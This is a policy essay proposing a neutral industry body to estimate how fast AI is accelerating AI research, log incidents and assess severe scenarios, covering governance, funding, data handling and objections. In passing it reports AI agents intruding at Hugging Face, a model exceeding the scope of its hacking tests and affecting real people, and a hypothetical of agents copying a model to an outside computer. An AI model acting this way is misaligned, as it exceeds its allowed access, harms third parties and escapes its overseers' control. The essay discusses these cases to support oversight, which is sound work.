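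METR had less access for its October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge Anthropic's argument but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm.

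METR studied Anthropic's research speed in much more depth for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

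The access was still worth having. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

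METR needed no special access to study OpenAI's pretraining loss, because OpenAI published the figures for 13 models in November. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and the loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

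The figures alone can't show why. Another pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure ignores training after pretraining, and that scores depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces.

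*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, responded to OpenAI's loss curve with Anthropic's own. OpenAI had tested its models on its own code, so the two curves probably can't be put on the same scale. A neutral body could write new text, keep it secret and have every developer test its models on it. Measuring the loss per character would make the results comparable between models that split text differently. The results would show which firms had seen an acceleration, but wouldn't explain it.

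### What neutral means

A neutral body doesn't compete with any of the firms, and no developer can choose its questions alone, see another developer's data or change a finding. Government officials can't direct its findings or send its analysts to investigate a company. Governments should get each estimate at the same time as the public, except for urgent warnings.

Being neutral towards advocates is harder, because some want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster. The body should take no position on that. It should publish its method before it collects the data, so that nobody can suspect it of changing the method to get a more welcome answer. Neutrality doesn't require a middle position, so if the evidence points to a threefold speed-up, the body should publish that even if it helps one side.

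Neutrality also depends on personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But many people who understand how to train a frontier model have worked with those who do it, so banning all such friendships would exclude much of the expertise. Instead, the body could have its own office, make staff declare close relationships, and keep them off work on the companies concerned.

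### Where the comparison with ISACs fails

Members compete on much of the data this body needs, which isn't true of a list of hostile addresses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the terms of the earlier worked example, *c* is much higher than for a bank's warning, and many of the benefits go to the public rather than to the other members. Reciprocity probably won't be enough, and the body will need binding contracts.

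The small membership also weakens the usual penalty, expulsion. FS-ISAC can expel a bank and still have thousands of members. If a body with six members expelled the leading developer, it could no longer estimate what the most capable models can do.

Banks also share information because the same outsiders attack all of them. AI developers may have no such common attacker. The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's agents, so a developer that reports such an incident is reporting on itself. This is more like an airline reporting a bad landing, except that people outside the company may already have been harmed and have a right to know.

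Finally, the estimates could affect whether companies slow down. Pachocki proposed that developers each adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Under such a scheme, an estimate could determine whether a company trains its next model. AP (2026) has already reported METR's finding on Anthropic under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. Developers would therefore have much more reason to lobby over these estimates than ISAC members have to lobby over whether an address is hostile.

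### Scope, members and board

Several proposals from 2026 would do part of what this body would do. Pachocki's would give developers a common measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that each developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and promised that Anthropic would do so. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If the same evaluators worked inside every developer and could combine what they learned, they would come close to being the body described here.

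The founders should first limit the body's scope to the three questions of research speed, incidents and severe scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can lead members to share too much unimportant information and not enough of what matters. The body shouldn't circulate urgent technical warnings, because the Forum and the ISACs already do that. It also shouldn't write standards or license models, because members would then shape their answers to influence the rules.

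The body could first invite Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to join. All four took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies and is the nearest precedent for a joint product. Membership should then be open to any developer whose models pass a published capability threshold, so that the founding members can't use the body to shut out a competitor.

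Independent directors should hold a majority on the board, for example five seats out of nine. FS-ISAC's members hold nearly all its seats, which suits a body that sends them warnings but not one that may embarrass them. The developers should not choose the independent directors. A university, a scientific academy and an accounting body could each nominate some of the first group, who would then choose their own successors. Nobody who has worked for a member in the past three years should qualify. Dismissing the body's head should require seven of the nine votes, so that the four company directors could not do it even with the support of two independents.

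### Money and staff

Members should commit funding for five years and pay it into a common fund, with the board setting the budget. Otherwise a developer angry about a finding could withdraw its money as suddenly as the federal government cut the MS-ISAC's funding. No contributor should supply more than 15% of the income. Four developers could then cover at most 60%, and foundations and governments would have to provide the rest.

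Gifts in kind should count towards the cap, because an investigator who can't afford to work without a company's gift depends on that company. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The analysts should not own shares or options in any member. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), so an analyst who knew what its unreleased models could do might soon be able to trade on that knowledge. The ban should also cover funds that mainly invest in AI developers, and last for a year after an analyst leaves. The ban would make hiring expensive, since developers often pay partly in shares and the body would have to compete in cash.

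### Data, publication and warnings

The body should handle data according to how much harm a leak would do.

| Data | Where the analysts use it | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts of incidents and closed accounts** | Nowhere, because software adds up encrypted figures | Yearly totals |
| **Incident reports and transcripts** | The body's own secure room | Accounts of what happened, usually without names |
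| **Loss, computing use and tests of unreleased models** | Each developer's premises | Ranges and written judgements |

The most valuable data would therefore never be gathered in one place. Analysts would bring back only agreed summary figures and compare them in the secure room.

The body needs a contractual right to publish its conclusions. A developer could ask it to remove a trade secret or a detail that would help an attacker, and an independent referee would rule on the request within 30 days. The developer could not veto a conclusion or delay it any further. If the body removes evidence, it should tell readers how much the conclusion depends on that evidence, as METR already does. It could also publish both the original and updated versions of a review and describe the differences, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report.

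The body needs a duty to warn the authorities as well as a right to publish, because publishing is too slow in an emergency. If analysts find that agents have copied a frontier model to an outside computer, they should tell the developer at once. If the developer has not alerted the authorities within 24 hours, the body should do so. The Forum is right that firms share less when sharing can trigger a formal report, so the founders should write a short list of reportable events in advance. But the public would find it hard to trust the body again if they learned it had kept quiet about a serious danger.

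### Antitrust review and exit

The 2015 sharing law would not protect forecasts or figures on research speed. Before collecting any data, the founders should describe the whole plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, as the energy researchers at EPRI did. An outside antitrust lawyer should then check each publication. Developers should never see each other's answers, and the body should not host discussions of common limits. Each developer can decide for itself whether to adopt limits after reading the published estimate.

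A member should be able to leave with a year's notice, but should still pay what it promised. The body would delete that firm's raw data and keep the published estimates. It would announce the departure, because readers need to know that later estimates cover fewer firms. It should also start a new series, so that nobody can subtract one total from the next to work out the departing firm's figures. After five years the body should close unless the board votes to renew it.

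### An illustrative first year

All the members, money and results in this example are invented. Four developers join, and each pays 15% of a $12 million budget.

| Income | $ million | Spending | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers | 7.2 | Ten analysts | 4.0 |
| Three foundations | 3.0 | Eight security, legal and office staff | 2.0 |
| Two governments | 1.8 | Secure room and equipment | 2.0 |
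| | | Use of AI models for analysis | 1.6 |
| | | Outside lawyers and auditors | 0.9 |
| | | Reserve | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **Total** | **12.0** |

METR's work offers a rough check on these figures. Its study of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, so ten analysts could do similar studies of four developers in about eleven weeks. The money for AI models would pay for four investigations the size of the one at OpenAI. The budget is still four times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

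The body's only product that year is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In the first half of the year, the founders hire staff, get an answer from the Justice Department and agree on definitions with the members. They define the speed-up as a developer's rate of progress on shared tests and the secret text over the past twelve months, divided by its average rate in 2024 and 2025.

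The analysts then visit each developer. To separate the effect of AI from that of bigger computers, they ask the developer to pick 40 research tasks and toss a coin for each. On heads, staff use the newest internal model, and on tails, they use one from a year earlier. The difference in how long the tasks take shows how much the newer model helps with such tasks, but not how much it helps with choosing what to research.

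The four developers have speed-ups of 2.0, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, an average of 1.5. If the body published that average, the first developer could work out that its three rivals averaged 1.33. The body instead publishes a range it fixed in advance, 1.25 to 1.75, so the first developer can conclude only that its rivals averaged between 1.0 and 1.67. The body adds that AI probably caused more than half of the speed-up, and explains what evidence would change that assessment.

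A power company could use this without knowing any developer's figure. If it had expected attackers to be able to break into its network in 18 months at the old pace, it should now plan for 10 to 14 months.

### Objections

The body could become a cover for collusion, because developers that all receive the same estimate could use it to hold back products together and claim they did so for safety. Publishing the estimate to everyone at once helps, because customers and regulators can then watch how developers respond. But companies can also coordinate using public information. The remaining risk is a strong reason to keep the body out of any negotiation over limits.

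Others will expect the funders to capture the body. The cap on contributions and the independent majority address financial influence, but METR took no payment and still worried about discouraging companies from cooperating. Access matters more than money here. Five-year contracts would make access harder to withdraw, but a developer could still break the contract, pay the damages and end access. Gyges's criticism that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has would largely apply to this body too.

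A more practical worry is that such a body could increase secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves without one. If one had existed, they might have given the data only to it. The body should therefore accept confidential data only when the developer explains why it can't publish the data, and should list every type of data it receives. It should also encourage developers to publish more, even if that leaves it with less to do.

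Government institutes already do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its hacking tests in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report. The neutral body should leave such testing to the institutes, which have the expertise, because if it ran its own tests it would have to investigate any accidents it caused. The incident shows that testers can cause harm themselves, since the institute had deliberately left the internet connected.

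The institutes are less suited to joint estimates because each answers to one government, which may also buy AI from the developers or want them to beat foreign rivals. Still, if an institute could get the same data from every leading developer and publish without a minister's approval, there would be little reason to set up a separate body.

The hardest objection to answer is that firms will withhold important information. The body can make withholding more difficult by drawing its own random samples instead of accepting samples the company chose, having a senior executive sign a statement that the data are complete, and interviewing staff in private. These checks should catch carelessness, such as Anthropic's incomplete first search, but they may not reveal a model a developer has decided to hide.

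### The case for compulsory reporting

A law could cover developers that refuse to join, set the same definitions for everyone and punish a company that hides a model. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, as a developer could under a voluntary scheme. A law would also expose all developers to the same risk, whereas one that joins a voluntary body takes a risk its rivals can avoid, so the most cautious companies may disclose the most while the reckless ones stay out.

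Legally requiring companies to share information has drawbacks. Companies that fear punishment tend to send little more than the law requires, and only after their lawyers have read it. A legal definition of an incident may also be out of date within a year. A new law can also weaken existing ones. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that was a variation on the proposed Frontier Act. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

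The case for a legal duty to report is strongest for incidents, because a legislature can define a break-in or a stolen model reasonably well, and a count of incidents is of little use if some developers don't take part. The case is weaker for estimates of research speed, because experts still disagree about how to measure it, and a voluntary body can change its method without waiting for a legislature. The law could require developers to keep the incident logs that METR wants and to let the body read them. If developers then refused to supply data on research speed, lawmakers could make that compulsory too. Aviation and nuclear power both combine voluntary sharing with a regulator that has real powers, and the evidence that INPO works on its own is weak.

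### When not to found it

The founders should give up if the developer with the most capable models won't join, or if fewer than four developers will. An estimate that omits the leader could be badly wrong about how fast frontier AI is advancing, and readers might trust it more than they should because the body calls itself neutral. With only two or three members, even an estimate given as a wide range could reveal one member's confidential information.

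They should also stop if developers insist on a veto over conclusions. METR accepted a veto for a short review and published its criticism anyway, but a permanent body would face the threat of one every time it wrote something unwelcome. Funding for only a year or two is another bad sign, because the body would be applying for its next grant just as it published its first finding.

Some obstacles may lie outside the developers' control. If the Justice Department indicates that it would sue, the founders should change or abandon the plan. If security experts can break into the secure room during a trial, the body should not accept real data, because it could help a thief more than it helps the public.

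Finally, the founders should ask a few governments, insurers and power companies what they would do differently if the estimate were 1.2 rather than 2. If none of them can name a decision that would change, the estimate would not justify the serious risk to the developers' secrets.
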